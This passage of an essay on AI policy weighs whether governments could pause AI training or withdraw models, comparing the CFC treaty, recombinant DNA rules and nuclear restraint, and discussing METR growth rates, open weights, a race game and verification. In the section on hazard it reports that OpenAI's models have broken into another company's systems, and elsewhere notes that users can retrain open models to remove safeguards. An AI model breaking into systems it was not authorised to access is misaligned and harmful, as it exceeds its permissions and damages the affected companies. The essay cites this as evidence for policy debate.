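Advance notice would help owners use up their equipment. Three years' notice would cover half the life of a new server, but at METR's rate of progress, developers would go through ten doublings in that time. Another year of CFC production added a fairly predictable amount of chlorine to the air, whereas another year of AI training might produce a much more dangerous kind of model. A government worried enough to order a pause would therefore probably give little notice.

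Companies can revise their own decisions quickly, as OpenAI did when it restored GPT-4o and when it resumed training in October. No treaty on AI training provides for scheduled reviews and expert panels, as the Montreal Protocol does. A government that ordered a long pause would have to set up a review procedure at the same time, or risk revising its rules as slowly as NIH revised those on recombinant DNA.

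### Could the work move elsewhere?

A pause would be easiest to enforce through chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few laboratories, mainly in the United States and China, train the most capable models. The CFC treaty was also helped by the small number of producers and by its limits on trade with non-members. Restrictions on chips could work similarly, but they would become less effective as China makes more of its own.

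Many of China's best models have open weights, meaning their developers have published the trained parameters so that anyone can download and run them. In December 2026 The Rundown AI reported that Amazon had released an open-weight model, Ergo, as an American alternative to the Chinese ones, and that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests.

No one can recall model weights once they are published. OpenAI could remove GPT-4o and bring it back because it controlled the only copies. Once people have downloaded a model, a government can order websites to take it down, but the copies on private computers still work. A file can last as long as someone keeps a copy, whereas old refrigerators containing CFCs eventually wore out. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards.

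Open models weaken a withdrawal more than a pause. Suppose a government withdraws a closed model and the best open model is six months behind it. At METR's rate of growth in task length, the open model could handle tasks about a third as long, and its successors would catch up in six months if training continued. But training those successors would still take large numbers of chips, so a pause on training could keep them from catching up, although today's open models would remain in circulation.

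The United States and China have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed on anything that would stop training. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI under human control. According to Voice of America, the US treasury secretary said the two countries had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

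### How much progress would a delay forgo?

Walters thought the NIH rules had delayed recombinant DNA research by two or three years at most. The same delay would cover far more progress in AI. At 3.6 months per doubling:

24 months ÷ 3.6 = 6.7 doublings, a factor of about 100

36 months ÷ 3.6 = 10 doublings, a factor of about 1,000

METR put the longest time horizon among public models at about 27 hours in November 2026. A hundredfold increase would bring it to 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and a thousandfold increase would bring it to about 14 years.

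The growth rate seems fairly well measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

Whether the rate will last is much less certain. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025), an earlier METR paper, found that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, tasks would become 11 to 35 times longer in two to three years, instead of 100 to 1,000 times.

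Progress could also speed up again if AI does more of the research. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced at about twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably caused most of the increase but had no decisive evidence (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

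Doublings of the time horizon are also not equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people between two minutes and half an hour were almost as hard as each other for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

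METR's measure also favours tasks whose answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The research group Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is harder to check.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a large gap between such measurements and daily work. Extrapolating from METR's data suggests that the best models in September could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI imply a task length of about 12 minutes at the same success rate. Staff may sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could finish, which would make the second figure too low. Even so, the gap is a strong reason not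 to treat a hundredfold increase in time horizon as a hundredfold gain in useful work.

The calculation measures lost ground in only two situations. If one company or country stops for two years while others continue, it falls about seven doublings behind them. If everyone stops for two years, the world loses about seven doublings of progress, provided the trend would otherwise have continued. A shortage of chips, electricity or credit could have slowed progress even without a stop.

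A general pause would only delay the technology. If training stopped everywhere from December 2026 to December 2028 and then resumed at the old pace, the models otherwise expected in December 2028 would arrive in December 2030. As with recombinant DNA, delaying every future benefit by two years would reduce its present value by about 6.6 per cent at the British discount rate, however many doublings fit into those two years. The loss could still be an enormous sum if the benefits are large, and people who die waiting for a new treatment would never receive it.

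Progress might be faster after a pause than before it. If companies kept buying chips and studying better methods during the pause, they could train much larger models as soon as it ended. This would shorten the overall delay, but it could also make the pause less useful for safety, because a sudden jump in ability would give researchers less time to find faults.

### What writers have taken from the history

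The most direct argument from history is that people often decline to pursue valuable technologies. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) includes nuclear energy, human cloning and geoengineering among its examples. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators did not allow human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace concludes that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume.

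The cases on the list show that restraint is possible, but in some of them it may also have done harm. If, to use invented figures, trials could have produced a vaccine ten years earlier and that vaccine had prevented a tenth of the deaths, then the ban led to half a million avoidable deaths. Anyone who cites such cases as evidence that society can stop AI should also count the harm that stopping did.

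*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, examines technologies that governments delayed or left unbuilt even though people at the time thought them inevitable. States began or considered at least 30 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a bomb. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up plans for weapons that would spread radioactive dust. Maas argues that people underestimate how common such restraint is because few remember weapons that were never built.

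The argument is partly persuasive, but motives are hard to establish. Governments may have dropped some projects simply because the projects did not work well. Maas suggests that early electric cars declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. The nuclear example also shows that restraint by most countries can leave a few with a dangerous technology.

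In its March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited gain-of-function research as one example of a field that society had paused. The comparison is weak because the US government had withheld public money from 21 projects, whereas the Institute was asking private companies to pause work they were funding themselves.

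Asilomar is a better precedent for a voluntary halt by scientists, and its safety rules also offered a way to resume work. Grace compared it with AI in 2015 and concluded that experts had found the two dangers about equally hard to assess. Recombinant DNA was less novel, because people already had experience with dangerous microbes and with species introduced from other continents. Concern about it also had more support from leading scientists at the time. That difference has narrowed. In 2022 Grace reported that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 per cent.

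The Montreal Protocol is the more useful model for an AI treaty, because governments acted before the proof of harm was complete and tightened the limits later. But many CFC users already had substitutes. The gases also did much the same damage wherever people released them, whereas the danger from an AI model depends on who uses it, which systems it can access and which safeguards it has.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects the idea that history follows a fixed course. The essay responds to Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy and argues that the future of AI is "already written". Drago replies that people can speed up safer technologies relative to riskier ones. This is an argument for moving to a different kind of AI, and its weakest point is that no substitute has been proven.

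### Rewards, rivalry, hazard and verification

**AI offers far more money than most of the technologies in these lists.** Maas concedes that restraint was easier in the past when a project's success was distant and uncertain and it had nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each new model. Grace's examples show that large rewards do not make a technology unstoppable, but few of them involved an industry investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The size of the rewards is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a short pause, because companies could keep selling their existing models during the pause.

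**Military rivalry.** A government may fear that a rival will refuse to stop or will continue in secret. Grace uses a game to test whether this fear makes racing sensible. Each of two sides can build an advanced AI or pass. A side that builds loses 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes 10 from the other. If there is no danger, building is always the better choice. In a second version, any building brings a 50 per cent chance of a disaster in which each side loses 10. The table gives your average result in that version as one of the two sides.

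| Your choice | The other side passes | The other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each side is better off building only if the other side builds. Talks can therefore help, because two sides that trust each other both prefer to stop.

The result depends on the numbers, which Grace made up. With a 10 per cent chance of disaster, building alone brings an average gain of 7, so both sides would race. If each side lost more than 80 units in a disaster, eight times what the winner could take, building alone would not be worth even a 10 per cent risk. The reply to the rivalry objection therefore works only if both governments think a disaster is fairly likely or would be extremely damaging, and neither has acted as if it thinks so.

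**Unclear hazard.** Scientists could describe the chemical reaction by which CFCs destroyed ozone, but nobody can describe the expected path from a future AI model to a catastrophe in the same detail. The fears about recombinant DNA proved largely unfounded, but biologists in 1974 did not know that, and their seven-month halt was easy to defend. The evidence about AI is also better than it was a few years ago, because OpenAI's models have broken into another company's systems. This supports short halts tied to specific dangers more clearly than a pause of several years, which would need stronger evidence because much more would be lost.

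**Verification.** Scientists detected illegal production of CFC-11 in eastern China by measuring the gas in the atmosphere, which anyone with the right instruments could do. Secret AI training leaves no such trace in the air. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity, and track where advanced chips go. They would still have to tell whether a data centre was training a new model or running an old one, which would probably require access to the machines. Verification also gets harder over time, because better methods let developers train an equally capable model with fewer chips, in a building that is easier to hide.
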